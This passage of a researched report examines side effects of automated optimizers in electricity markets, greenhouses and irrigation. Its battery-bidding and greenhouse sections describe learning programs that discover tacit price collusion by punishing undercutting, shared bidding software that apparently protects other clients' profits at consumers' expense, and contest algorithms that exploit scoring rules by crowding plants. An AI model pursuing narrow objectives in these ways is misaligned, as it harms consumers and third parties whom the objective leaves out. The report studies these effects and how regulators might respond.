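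An experiment with public chargers in Utrecht, which Hirth also reviews, shows one way to avoid this. The company running the chargers minimized its costs, but its network charge depended on the load on the local transformer. The designers also capped the cheapest price tiers to prevent a delayed peak. Congestion occurred 1.3% of the time, compared with 1.6% under uncontrolled charging. This was the only field study in the review that found no new peak.

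Heating is harder to reschedule than car charging, because people who need a warm house at 7 pm can't put off heating it until 3 am. Zhang therefore mainly recommends better insulation. If insulation halved the heat loss of the 10,000 homes, they would need heat pumps only half the size, which would draw 25 MW instead of 50 if they all started together. Insulating existing homes would cost far more than adding a random delay to their thermostats, but it would lower the peak regardless of when the thermostats switched the heating on.

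## Grid batteries and automated bidding

A grid battery, unlike a household car charger, can be large enough to change the price of electricity. Its owner buys power when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive, and software usually decides when. The software's objective is the owner's profit, which leaves out what consumers pay and how secure the grid is.

Australia offers the best evidence because its market operator, AEMO, publishes every battery's bids. The country's main market, the National Electricity Market, covers the east and south-east. Energy-Storage.news' *Australia's battery storage fleet triples daily load-shifting as 4.4GW comes online* (2026) reports that 4,445 MW of new batteries joined that market in the year to March 2026. Average battery output rose from 98 MW to 359 MW.

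### How a battery earns money

Suppose a battery can deliver 100 MW for two hours, or 200 MWh, and loses 15% of the energy it takes in. At midday, when solar power is plentiful, the owner buys 235 MWh at 20 Australian dollars per MWh, for $4,700. In the evening the owner sells 200 MWh at $180 per MWh, for $36,000, and makes $31,300 before wear and other costs.

Batteries also earn money by helping to control the grid's frequency. Australia's grid runs at about 50 hertz (cycles per second). Frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when there is too much generation. AEMO pays batteries and power stations to stand by to correct large deviations, such as those after the sudden loss of a power station, and they are paid even if nothing goes wrong.

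The two sources of income compete for the same capacity. A battery that is already discharging at full power cannot raise its output when the frequency falls, so its owner has to decide how much capacity to keep free.

### What the bidding software does

Every five minutes, AEMO accepts the cheapest combination of offers that meets demand. The last offer it needs sets the price for everyone in that region. A battery can divide its output among ten price bands, and its charging among another ten. Band prices lock at 12.30 pm the day before, but the owner can rebid, which means moving capacity between bands, until just before each five-minute interval.

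The best offer depends on what the stored energy could earn later. If the price is likely to reach $300 at 7 pm, selling the last megawatt-hour for $150 at 5 pm gives up $150. Programs such as Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic forecast prices, estimate this opportunity cost, and use it to set offers, along with the battery's charge and the owner's limits on wear and risk. When the price forecast rises, a program might move 60 MW from a $120 band to a $300 band, then move it back five minutes later.

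*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) argues that the bidding calculation is so complex that owners rarely override the result. Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) describes bidding systems as tools that carry out a human trader's strategy, and says a trader often triggers a rebid by changing a setting. Both accounts can be true if people choose the strategy and software chooses nearly all the individual bids.

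There are too many bids for people to review closely. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) counted them in its *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026).

| Bids in the National Electricity Market | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All rebids | 5.4 million | 73 million |
| Rebids by batteries | 2.6 million | 49 million |
| Bids per registered unit | About 23,000 | 189,000 |

The 2025 figure works out to one bid per unit every three minutes across the energy and frequency services markets. New units account for only a small part of the growth. Batteries were the largest cause, and the 2021 change from half-hourly to five-minute settlement gave all participants more reason to update their offers.

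The AER says that faster bidding can make the market more efficient, and that new batteries helped lower evening prices in 2025. But rapid changes in offers may make prices harder to predict. *Balance of Power*, a thesis on the Australian market, estimates that a battery scheduled from the available price forecasts could lose between 6% and about 50% of its revenue. It recommends considering stricter market rules to encourage bids that are less likely to cause sudden changes in the forecasts.

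### The Hornsdale case

Australia's best-known battery failure involved software other than bidding software. It happened at the Hornsdale Power Reserve, a battery in South Australia that had a capacity of 100 MW in 2019. Its owner sold frequency services, and Tesla helped operate and maintain it. *Australian Energy Regulator v Hornsdale Power Reserve Pty Ltd* (Federal Court of Australia, 2022) sets out the facts that both sides accepted.

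On 23 July 2019, Tesla updated the battery's firmware, the software built into its equipment. The update changed a setting called droop, which determines how strongly the battery responds to a change in frequency, from 1.7% to 3.7%. A higher droop means a weaker response. The court's figures fit this formula for a fall in frequency:

response = 100 MW × (49.85 − frequency) ÷ 50 ÷ droop

The normal frequency range extends down to 49.85 hertz. If the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz, a droop of 1.7% would give 41 MW, the amount the owner had agreed to provide. A droop of 3.7% would give 19 MW, or 46% of that amount.

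The owner kept offering the full service, and AEMO kept paying for it. On 9 October, a power station at Kogan Creek in Queensland failed and the frequency fell. Hornsdale's response was too small, although it still helped the grid recover. AEMO told the owner about the shortfall on 12 November, and Tesla corrected the setting two days later.

The court accepted that the firmware update had caused the breaches and that they were inadvertent. It did not find that a bidding program had chosen to sell more than the battery could deliver. The cause was therefore closer to an equipment fault than to a side effect of optimization.

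Even so, the case shows a weakness that a bidding program could share. The standby payment arrives whether or not the battery could respond, so a program that tracks only revenue would not detect that the battery had stopped responding. The judge noted that this kind of breach becomes apparent only when the grid needs the service.

### Sudden swings and empty batteries

A battery can switch from charging to discharging almost instantly. Suppose ten batteries of 100 MW each charge when the price is below $50 and discharge when it is above $70. If the price jumps from $49 to $71, they could go from using 1,000 MW to supplying 1,000 MW, a swing of 2,000 MW. AEMO's auction limits such swings because it accepts only as much output as the grid needs, but many batteries changing their offers together can still alter which power stations run from one interval to the next.

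AEMO has more trouble when a battery's output differs from the instructed level. WattClarity's *Looking more at (commissioning) operations at Waratah BESS through August 2025* (2025) reproduces a notice about a large battery in New South Wales that was 638 MW away from that level for ten minutes on 29 August 2025. Engineers were still commissioning the battery, and the notice gives no cause, so the incident is not evidence against its bidding software. AEMO is also concerned about batteries that respond correctly but very fast, and its *2025 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2025) lists their reaction to distant frequency disturbances as a priority risk.

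A battery may also be empty when the grid needs it most. In an invented example, a battery has 50 MWh left at 6 pm and can sell it for $400 per MWh, or $20,000 in total. There is a 1% chance that a power station will fail later and push the price to $15,000. Otherwise the energy will sell for $100. The expected revenue from waiting is:

0.01 × 50 × $15,000 + 0.99 × 50 × $100 = $12,450

The program therefore sells at 6 pm, which is the right decision for the owner. But if each megawatt-hour missing in the shortage would cost consumers $50,000, keeping the energy in the battery would be worth almost $30,000 on average, so selling early is wrong for the grid. Australia's price cap, $20,300 per MWh in 2025–26, limits how much an owner can earn by keeping energy for an emergency.

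Australia's 2025 record is better than this example might suggest. AER says that batteries appear to have reduced the number of very high prices by adding supply at those times. From April to June, 61 of the 66 periods with prices above $5,000 per MWh fell on three days. AER's *Electricity prices above $5,000 MWh* (2025) attributes them to high demand, little wind, coal-plant outages and network limits, with rebidding as a contributing factor. An empty battery will have greater consequences as grids rely more on storage. In 2025, batteries in Texas supplied more than 7 GW during the evening rise in demand for the first time, Eschenbaum notes.

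### Learned price coordination in simulations

Competing companies can keep prices high without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. One way is to punish price cuts. If one company undercuts the others, they lower their prices for a while to make the cut unprofitable, and then all the companies return to the high price. A learning program might discover this strategy by trial and error because it earns more profit over time.

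Australia's energy rule-maker, the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), considers the country's electricity market vulnerable to algorithmic collusion. Its 2024 staff paper, *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, notes that electricity is the same whichever generator produces it, demand hardly responds to price, and competitors face each other every five minutes with plenty of information about one another. The paper cites a well-known simulation in which pricing programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. It also cites a study of German petrol stations, where average margins rose by 9% after stations adopted pricing software, and by 29% in areas with only two competitors.

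*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) tested the idea in a simulated electricity market. Four generators, each run by a learning program, served a small network with seven connection points. The researchers varied demand, costs and network limits to make 18 versions of the market, then tested three suspicious ones more closely.

In one test, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou forced a generator to pursue its own short-term profit. In two of the three markets, competitors responded by lowering their bids, which reduced that generator's profit, and later raised them again. Undercutting in those two markets was also profitable at first but left the generators worse off once everyone responded. The third market had high prices but no sign of such punishment, so the researchers attributed its prices to ordinary market power.

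They then retrained the programs with almost no memory and little weight on future profit. The punishment disappeared, but the bids did not consistently fall. Much of the high price therefore came from bottlenecks in the network, which can leave one generator with little local competition. A regulator that looked only at prices could not tell whether punishment or bottlenecks had raised them.

The simulation depends on several strong assumptions. Demand, costs and the network stayed fixed within each market. Each program learned over 100,000 rounds, which would take almost a year at one round every five minutes. During training, part of the learning system could use information about all the generators, although the programs did not communicate when they bid. None of the generators was a battery, whose charge would have made each decision depend on earlier ones. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou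 call their results an alarm bell rather than conclusive evidence.

No published study appears to have shown separate bidding programs learning to coordinate in a real electricity market. However, there is real-world evidence about competitors that use the same program.

### Shared software in the real market

Eschenbaum used company documents and other public sources to link 42 Australian batteries to 11 software providers. Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic ran about two-thirds of the batteries' combined capacity. Eschenbaum then asked whether each battery's bids made sense for its own owner, or only if the software also counted the profits of other owners who used it.

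To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose a battery could sell 10 MW more at $200, but its energy would be worth $160 later. The extra supply would lower the price to $198, so the owner would gain 10 × $38 ÷ 12, or about $32, in five minutes. Other owners' batteries on the same software are selling 300 MW and would lose 300 × $2 ÷ 12, or $50. A program working only for the first owner would sell. Holding back makes sense only if the program weights the other owners' losses at least 32 ÷ 50, or 0.64, times as heavily as the first owner's gain.

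Eschenbaum made about 49,000 changes of this kind to real evening bids and recalculated the market's result each time. The estimated weight was close to 1 when one provider controlled roughly 30% to 70% of the battery capacity offered near the market price. Below 30% there was no sign of the effect, and above 70% there were too few separate owners for a reliable test.

A fall in price hurts every battery that is selling, so the pattern might have been unrelated to shared software. To check, Eschenbaum replaced the batteries on the same software with 500 groups of similar batteries on other software. None of these groups explained the bids as well.

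He estimates the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year. The average price effect was $2.70 per MWh, which would cost consumers $1,800 every five minutes in a region using 8,000 MW. The estimate leaves out six days of extreme prices, including the three in June 2025, and assumes that no other bids would have changed.

This is the strongest evidence of a harmful side effect from battery bidding, but it is indirect. Eschenbaum could not inspect the programs or the owners' private contracts. For the weakest of his results, a hidden cost of $8 per MWh would explain the bids equally well. The test also doesn't show that the programs learned to hold back, since a shared design or shared default settings might have the same effect. Fluence says that Mosaic is fundamentally different from the pricing algorithms that the AEMC paper discusses. That may be true, but Eschenbaum's result doesn't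 depend on the programs being able to learn.

Ownership can also lead companies to hold back battery capacity. AER compared seven batteries in New South Wales when supply was tightest in 2025. The two that were their owners' only generating assets offered 60% of their capacity below the market price, compared with 35% for the five owned by companies with larger portfolios. A company with other power stations gains more from a high price, whichever software it uses. AER found no sustained market power across the market.

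### How well the rules fit the harms

Australian law prohibits false or misleading bids. Owners must rebid as soon as practicable after conditions change and give a specific, verifiable reason. These rules target deception, but a program can keep prices high without deceiving anyone. The AEMC says a generator may rebid based on its own beliefs, even unreasonable ones. The Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission in response to the AER's consultation paper* (2026) argues that nobody can currently tell a legitimate reason from a simple wish for more profit. At 73 million rebids a year, the regulator would have to check 200,000 reasons a day.

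The regulator's newest guidance, AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026), deals more directly with shared software. AER expects bids made through a common provider to be independent and to reflect each owner's plant and commercial aims, and warns that software providers may be liable for breaches. It also says owners should be able to check or adjust bids before they reach AEMO, and should keep records of the program's inputs, logic and outputs. But a record of one bid may look reasonable even if the bid protects the profits of the provider's other customers. Detecting that would require a comparison across owners, as in Eschenbaum's test. The guidance is not binding, and AER (2026) has delayed revising its formal rebidding guideline.

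Limits on how fast output can change are better suited to sudden swings. If a 300 MW battery could change by only 20 MW a minute, going from full charging to full discharging would take half an hour. The limit would have to exempt frequency services, which are valuable because they are fast. Modo Energy's *Australia* explains that when a battery strays from its instructions, AEMO fixes it at its actual output and rebalances the market around it. This remedy does not address large swings that AEMO's auction has approved.

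Market rules also require a plant to be able to comply with its bids at all times, so a battery must hold enough charge for any service it has sold. Delivering 41 MW for five minutes takes only 3.4 MWh, so the rule protects against short frequency disturbances while holding back little energy. It doesn't protect against a long evening shortage, because an empty battery that has offered nothing still complies. Requiring the battery to keep 50 MWh until late evening would prevent the early sale in the example above, but would cost the owner about $7,500 a night in expected revenue.

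Grid operators can also leave a battery with less charge when they act to keep the grid secure. Energy-Storage.news' *Grid security trumps battery storage economics as AEMO directs Torrens Island operations* describes two November days when AEMO stopped a South Australian battery from charging for seven and a half hours for this reason. Those were the cheapest hours to charge, so the battery may have had less energy to sell in the evening. The owner may be eligible for compensation.

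Penalties work best when somebody can detect the breach. Hornsdale's owner paid a $900,000 penalty, about 8% of its 2019 profit, and repaid $3.4 million of the $6.4 million it had received for the affected services. The error lasted 114 days, so the repayment was about $30,000 a day. The owner now checks the battery's frequency response at least once a week and after major disturbances. A weekly check would have cut the overpayment to roughly $200,000, and would catch the same fault whether a person or a program wrote the bids.

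Deciding what information to publish is harder. The AEMC paper advised against publishing data that reveal a competitor's ability to store or generate electricity. In July 2025, AEMO began to publish each region's total battery charge every five minutes, and each battery's charge a day later. Eschenbaum found that batteries made better use of their energy after that. A different energy bid would have earned at least $1 more in 8.8% of sampled intervals, down from 21.7% before the change.

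But the timing of rebids also became more closely matched among batteries in the same region that shared a provider. The average correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.35, while for batteries with different providers it stayed below 0.05. Limiting any one provider's share of a region's batteries could reduce this coordination without hiding useful information, although some owners would have to change software.

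## Greenhouses run by algorithms

The owner of a heated greenhouse, like the owner of a grid battery, buys energy and hopes to sell something worth more, so profit is a natural objective for an optimizer. But a plant's health is harder to measure than a battery's charge, and a plant can grow weak or catch a disease well before the problem shows in the harvest.

The best evidence comes from the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, a contest run by Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands. In each round, five teams used algorithms to grow the same crop in identical 96-square-metre compartments, and a sixth compartment served as a reference. Four rounds have finished since 2018. Wageningen University & Research's *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* announces a fifth for 2026, but its results do not appear to be out yet.

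### What the controller sets

*Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2019) describes the controls in the first round. Every five minutes, a team's program could send new setpoints for heating, roof vents, humidity, carbon dioxide and the time between waterings. It also controlled the lamps and two movable screens, one to keep heat in and one to block light. A conventional climate computer then operated the equipment. The teams also chose the nutrients and sent weekly pruning instructions to the greenhouse staff.

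Many of these settings affect one another. Lamps help plants grow but also warm the air. Open vents remove heat and moisture but also let out carbon dioxide that the grower has paid for. On a sunny day with the vents wide open, the equipment may be unable to reach its carbon dioxide setpoint.

Photosynthesis responds to a change in light in less than a second, but the effect on harvest weight takes weeks to appear. In the first round, a cucumber took between 11 and 24 days to grow from flower to harvest, and grew faster in warmer air. Leaving more fruit on the plant helps only if the plant gets enough light during that time. Otherwise it drops its young fruit. A team called AiCU had the most fruit per square metre but kept its greenhouse fairly cool and dim, and lost an extremely high share of the fruit.

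### Cucumbers and cherry tomatoes

The 2018 round lasted about four months. Net profit counted for 50% of the score, a jury's opinion of the algorithm for 30%, and sustainability for 20%. Sustainability was measured by the energy, carbon dioxide, water and pesticide used per kilogram of cucumbers. Dutch growers ran the sixth compartment, and only one team, Sonoma, made more profit than they did.

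The next round lasted six months and used cherry tomatoes, whose price depended on the season and the fruit's sugar content. *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) reports that all five teams made more profit than the growers.

| Result | Cucumbers: Sonoma | Cucumbers: growers | Tomatoes: winner | Tomatoes: growers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net profit (euros per m²) | 24.78 | 21.18 | 6.86 | 3.10 |
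| Electricity (kWh per kg) | 3.59 | 3.02 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| Heat (kWh per kg) | 2.49 | 3.20 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| Carbon dioxide supplied (kg per kg) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Water (litres per kg) | 4.91 | 5.52 | 25.0 | 27.4 |

Sonoma won by using its lamps heavily. Growers reckon that 1% more light gives about 1% more crop, and electricity was cheap. For each kilogram of cucumbers, Sonoma used 19% more electricity than the growers but 22% less heat, so its total energy use was about the same.

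The effect on the climate depends on the source of the electricity. If the heat came from burning natural gas, at about 0.2 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, Sonoma's heat saving avoided 0.14 kg for each kilogram of cucumbers. Emissions from its extra electricity would outweigh that saving on any grid that emits more than about 0.25 kg per kilowatt-hour. The profit calculation included the cost of the energy but not its emissions.

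Some teams did much worse. In 2018, deep_greens kept its greenhouse very warm, probably to speed up the fruit, and used more than four times as much heat per kilogram as the growers. A lost connection and several days with very little water also reduced its harvest. In 2020, DIGILOG used 26% more electricity per kilogram than the growers.

The rankings make these results look like stronger evidence about AI than they are. Each strategy ran in a single compartment, so luck may explain some of the differences. Sonoma's program relied on rules written by experts, and every team in the tomato round still had people involved in its decisions.

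### How the price of electricity changes the best strategy

Sonoma's figures show how much a profit-seeking strategy depends on energy prices. In the table below, each side's harvest and electricity use stay fixed, and only the price of electricity changes.

| Electricity price | Sonoma's profit (euros per m²) | Growers' profit (euros per m²) |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2018 | 24.78 | 21.18 |
| Doubled | 13.81 | 12.29 |
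| Tripled | 2.84 | 3.40 |

Sonoma spent €10.97 per square metre on electricity, €2.08 more than the growers' €8.89. At about 2.7 times the 2018 electricity price, that difference would grow enough to erase Sonoma's €3.60 lead. Above that price, an optimizer choosing between the two strategies would pick the growers' dimmer one. An optimizer free to choose any amount of light would cut back gradually as the price rose and more hours of lamplight cost more than they earned.

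Such a price rise is realistic. The 2018 costs imply a price of about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the strategies would break even at about 21 cents. By 2024, the contest was charging 30 cents during the day on weekdays and 20 cents at other times. More efficient LEDs had also replaced the sodium lamps by then, making lighting worthwhile at a somewhat higher price.

According to Wageningen University & Research's *Familiar face leads ‘Team Koala’ to win the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*, Kenneth Tran led the winning teams in 2018 and 2022. His second team won without lamps. Electricity cost more in 2022, and the crop grew in early summer, when sunlight was plentiful.

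In the 2020 contest, carbon dioxide cost 8 cents a kilogram for the first 12 kg per square metre. Hemming and colleagues simulated lower carbon dioxide setpoints and found that one team would lose tomatoes worth up to €1.80 per square metre, far more than it would save on gas. With carbon dioxide at that price, a program that maximizes profit is unlikely to stop supplying it, even when much of it escapes through the vents.

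### Humid air and disease

The 2020 winner used 61% less heat per kilogram than the growers, although its greenhouse was slightly warmer. It did this partly by opening the vents less and letting the air become humid. The heat savings are immediate, but damp air can encourage fungal disease, which may take weeks to appear. The organisers reported no outbreak in the winner's compartment.

The cucumber round came closer to actual harm. The Croperators used their misting system heavily in late October, and in November small spots of fungal disease appeared on their plants. They were advised to lower the humidity, so they turned off the mist, opened the vents and kept the heating pipes hot. Their heating use then rose steeply, and over the whole round they used 52% more heat per kilogram than the growers. The timing fits misting as the cause of the disease, but Hemming and colleagues do not make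 that claim.

The training data could have hidden this risk. Before both rounds, teams could train their programs in simulated greenhouses that left out pests and diseases. A program that learned only from those simulations would treat humid air as a way to save heat with no drawback. A grower can prevent this by setting a humidity limit, but has to choose that limit from experience because the simulator cannot show at what humidity disease becomes likely.

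### Lettuce with brown edges

In 2022 the teams grew lettuce and were scored on net profit. *Lettuce Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Petropoulou, van Marrewijk and colleagues, 2023) reports that a head without visible defects earned 50 cents if it weighed at least 250 grams and 40 cents if it was slightly lighter. A deformed or badly underweight head earned nothing. Koala, Tran's team, made €5.93 per square metre and was the only team to beat the reference compartment, which made €4.64.

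Koala also used fewer resources. Judging by its costs, it supplied about 0.1 kg of carbon dioxide per kilogram of lettuce, compared with about 0.6 kg in the reference compartment. It used no electricity for lamps, while the reference used roughly 0.5 kWh per kilogram. Both used less than 0.2 kWh of heat per kilogram. The score did not include the cost of water, and the published results do not report how much was used.

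The programs also had to decide when to move the plants apart. Each team started with 92 heads per square metre and could reduce this in steps to 15. Keeping plants close together spreads the cost of the greenhouse over more heads, but the leaves then compete for light. Teams that waited until leaves covered more than 98% of the ground tended to have more malformed heads and worse tipburn, in which the leaf edges turn brown.

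Crowding was not the only cause, because VeggieMight had the lowest average density and still had both problems. But crowding may have cost MondayLettuce money. It had the highest density, at 36.7 heads per square metre, and would have earned €18.35 per square metre if every head had sold at the top price. It earned only €11.83 and made a small loss.

Petropoulou and colleagues say that the DigitalCucumbers team did irreversible damage by spacing its plants late, and they link the crowding to tipburn and malformed heads. Yet the team's income was €15.84 per square metre, almost exactly what its 31.7 heads would have earned if all had sold at the top price. Either the graders considered the damage too minor to matter, or the published figures contain an error.

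### Crowded tomato plants

The 2024 round used dwarf tomatoes, small potted plants that staff can harvest all at once. Maree, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato*, give the formula for profit, which in simplified form is:

daily profit per m² = (value of a pot − cost of growing it) × pots per m² ÷ days

The winning team, IDEAS, kept an average of 39.7 pots per square metre, compared with 25.3 in the organisers' compartment. It made €0.34 per square metre a day, while the organisers made €0.13. Both spent similar amounts per square metre, so IDEAS spread its costs over more pots. If IDEAS had used the organisers' density, with its own spending per square metre and value per pot unchanged, it would also have made about €0.13.

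The scoring rule encouraged this crowding. A pot's value stopped rising once it held 150 grams of ripe fruit, and every team grew at least 219 grams per pot. Adding more pots was therefore worth more than growing extra fruit on each one. Buyers of potted tomatoes mainly pay for how the plants look, but the organisers had no clear way to measure appearance and priced the fruit instead.

Maree and colleagues saw several "undesirable side-effects" of high plant density. In more than one compartment, lower leaves turned yellow and thin stems made the plants unstable and hard to move. The IDEAS plants were so entangled in October that staff struggled to separate them. HortiDaily wrote in *All-or-nothing strategy pays of in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* that the crop "did not look very pretty". These are clear side effects, because the score left out the condition of the plants. The harm was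 small in a contest, but a grower trying to sell the plants might lose much of the profit.

The profit formula also left out the cost of water, although it included electricity, heat and carbon dioxide. Average watering rates suggest that IDEAS supplied about 21 litres per kilogram of ripe tomatoes, compared with 15 in the organisers' compartment. The plants used less than this, because some of the water drained out of the pots and staff collected it. The other teams supplied between 11 and 28 litres per kilogram, which suggests that leaving out the cost of water allowed waste but did not make it inevitable. The organisers reported energy use by floor area rather than by kilogram of fruit.

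All the algorithms harvested 5 to 11 days later than was most profitable. This may have been deliberate, because a crop with less than a third of its fruit ripe was worth nothing, while a late harvest only added costs. The organisers calculate that harvesting at the best time would have raised IDEAS's profit by 17% and another team's by 50%.

The organisers also used an algorithm in their compartment, so this round did not test algorithms against expert growers. IDEAS's harvest was equivalent to 45 kg per square metre a year, compared with about 30 kg for ordinary cherry tomatoes in commercial greenhouses. But the 45 kg figure is extrapolated from a single autumn crop, and holds only if the same result could be repeated all year.

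### Tencent's iGrow trial

The Chinese technology company Tencent tested its own system, iGrow, on tomatoes in the north-eastern province of Liaoning. Cao, Yao and colleagues (2021) report in *iGrow* that the system produced 10% more crop and 93% more net profit than expert growers.

iGrow uses three linked neural networks to simulate a greenhouse. The first predicts the indoor climate each hour, the second predicts how the plants will grow in that climate, and the third predicts the daily yield. A search program then looks for the temperature, light, carbon dioxide and watering settings that earn the most profit over the season. As the real crop grows, new measurements correct the simulator and the program searches again.

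The program gives income at harvest the same weight as costs today, so damage that takes months to appear still counts. But it gives no weight to anything after the season ends, such as disease that survives in the greenhouse and infects the next crop.

The large rise in profit reported for iGrow could come almost entirely from the larger crop, even if iGrow did not use much less energy. For example, a grower who spends 89 yuan to produce tomatoes and sells them for 100 yuan makes a profit of 11 yuan. Selling 10% more tomatoes at the same price and total cost would raise the profit to 21 yuan, an increase of 91%.

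### What commercial growers still decide

In Wageningen University & Research's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025), Hemming says that no commercial grower had fully automated a crop, although some used automatic temperature control. Companies have since sold systems that do more, such as Blue Radix's Crop Controller, which manages climate and watering. AIPH's *Blue Radix wins global AgTech Breakthrough Award for autonomous greenhouse solution* reports that more than 100 commercial vegetable sites use the system and that it cuts manual work at the climate computer by up to 80%. Growers still handle pest control, pruning and harvesting.

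People kept similar jobs in the 2024 contest. The algorithms ran the climate and watering and decided when to space and harvest the plants, but staff did the physical work and looked for pests. Teams earned bonus points for good choices of biological pest control, separately from the profit score. The organisers could also step in if the whole crop was at risk, and did so once, when a team's watering stopped because its program had misinterpreted the readings from a weighing scale.

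Some limits protected things that had no price in the score. The programs had to keep the black-out screen open from 10 am to 2 pm, because the bumblebees that pollinated the crop needed daylight to find their way back to the hive. They also had to keep it closed from 8 pm to midnight to comply with local rules on light pollution. Both limits are simple to check, and neither requires putting a price on the harm it prevents.

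Pest control may also become automated. Holmes (2026), in *Can computers grow better crops?*, reports that more than 50 growers in 13 countries use software from the Berlin company Hexafarms, which is developing automatic pest detection. Reliable detection would let a controller respond directly to an infestation, much as the nitrous oxide sensors did at Rennes. But if a camera finds pests only after they have spread, the grower would still have to decide beforehand how much risk to accept.

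## Irrigation and weed spraying in open fields

Greenhouse staff can collect the water that drains from pots, but in an open field, water that the crop does not take up sinks into the ground or runs off, and someone else may later pump it from a well or river. An optimizer that cuts this apparent waste can therefore leave less water for other people. Irrigation accounts for 70% of the fresh water people extract worldwide, according to *The paradox of irrigation efficiency* (Grafton, Williams and colleagues, 2018).

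Camera-guided weed sprayers reduce herbicide use, but they may leave some weeds alive. Those weeds can produce seed and cause problems in later years.

### How a saving can raise consumption

If a farmer applies 100 units of water to a field and the crop uses 60, the other 40 flow back to the local river and aquifer. The crop releases nearly all the water it uses into the air through its leaves, so the river and aquifer lose that water. With better control, the farmer can apply only 80 units, but the crop uses 72 of them.

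| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water applied | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Water the crop consumes | 60 | 72 | +20% |
| Water that returns to the river or aquifer | 40 | 8 | −80% |

The farm's water meter shows a 20% saving. But the river and aquifer now lose 72 units instead of 60.

Consumption rises only if the farmer grows more, switches to a crop that needs more water, or had been giving the old crop too little. To grow the same crop, the farmer would need to withdraw 60 ÷ 0.9, or about 67 units. Withdrawals and return flows would then both fall by 33 units, leaving as much water in the river and aquifer as before.

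The example also assumes that all the unused water returns. Some of it may evaporate from wet soil, blow away as spray or drain into salty ground where nobody can use it. If half of the unused water were lost this way, total losses would fall from 80 units to 76, a real saving of 5%. In this example, better control saves water overall if more than 37.5% of the unused water is unrecoverable. Soil-moisture sensors cannot measure that share because it depends on what happens to the water after it leaves the field.

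### The Kansas sprinklers

The best evidence of a rebound comes from efficient irrigation equipment, not machine learning. To slow the decline of the High Plains Aquifer, Kansas began paying up to 75% of the cost of better sprinklers in the late 1990s. Most farmers who upgraded bought dropped nozzles, which hang just above the crop so that less water evaporates or drifts away. Crops use about 90% of the water from these nozzles, compared with 85% from ordinary rotating sprinklers and 70% when farmers flood the furrows.

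Pfeiffer and Lin (2010), in *Does Efficient Irrigation Technology Lead to Reduced Groundwater Extraction?*, analysed records from about 20,000 wells a year between 1996 and 2005. With the same crops on the same area, a farmer with dropped nozzles pumped 11 acre-feet less than one who flooded the field. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover one acre one foot deep, and the average well supplied 129 acre-feet a year.) But corn growers with dropped nozzles also planted about 26 more acres of corn, which needs a lot of water. Once Pfeiffer and Lin included such changes, the efficient systems used more water in total.

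Farmers who already wanted to grow corn may have been the most eager to buy the nozzles, so this pattern does not prove that the nozzles caused the change. Pfeiffer and Lin therefore used differences in subsidies between counties. Subsidies should affect what farmers plant only by encouraging them to buy nozzles, although the data could not confirm this. They estimated that raising the share of farmland with dropped nozzles by one percentage point increased pumping by 1.7%, compared with ordinary rotating sprinklers. The rebound effect was over 100%, meaning that the extra water use exceeded the savings expected from the equipment.

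The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Pfeiffer and Lin write that the 1.7% is about 8,800 acre-feet in an average county. But the average county pumped about 69,000 acre-feet a year, and 1.7% of that is about 1,200 acre-feet.

Lin (2013) explains in *Paradox on the plains as water efficiency increases so can water use* that farmers could now profit from irrigating poorer soils and growing crops that need more water, because each unit pumped delivered more useful water. Kansas water rights also allow each holder a fixed amount a year, so a farmer could use the water the nozzles saved on other land. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that farmers adopt efficient irrigation to increase profits, and found little evidence that saving water influenced them.

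Similar results have come from other countries. Atlas of Science's *Confronting the paradox of irrigation efficiency*, a summary by Grafton and two co-authors, reports that subsidies for drip irrigation in Rajasthan, India, led farmers to apply and consume more water. In Morocco, drip irrigation reduced the flow of water back into already overused aquifers, and efficient irrigation had the same effect on an aquifer beside the Snake River in Idaho.

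A rebound is not inevitable. Berbel's *Literature review on rebound effect of water saving measures* finds contradictory results across studies and concludes that losses do not increase where authorities control water rights and prevent farmers from irrigating more land. *Does water-saving irrigation truly conserve water?* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also reports mixed results, noting growing evidence that water-saving technology can worsen regional water scarcity, particularly in dry areas.

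### What learned irrigation has saved

Learned controllers have reduced the water applied in several small trials. *Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field* (Ding, 2023) describes one that watered six almond trees in California. Each night it used soil readings and the weather forecast to choose how long to run each tree's sprinkler. Its reward was negative if the soil became too dry for good growth or contained more water than it could retain. Otherwise the reward was positive, and larger when the controller used less water.

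The controller makes one decision a night, so training it in a real orchard would have taken an estimated 384 years. Ding therefore trained it in a simulator calibrated with two months of soil readings from the six trees. In a 15-day trial, the controller used up to 9.52% less water than a common method that replaces the moisture the soil has lost since the last watering. Ding reports no harm to the trees, though 15 days is too short to show an effect on the harvest.

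The system had a safeguard against bad decisions. A soil model predicted the result of each action, and if the soil would become too wet or too dry, the system used the conventional method to set the amount instead. But the controller had trained on the same soil model. If the model underestimated how fast the soil dried, the controller could give too little water without triggering the safeguard.

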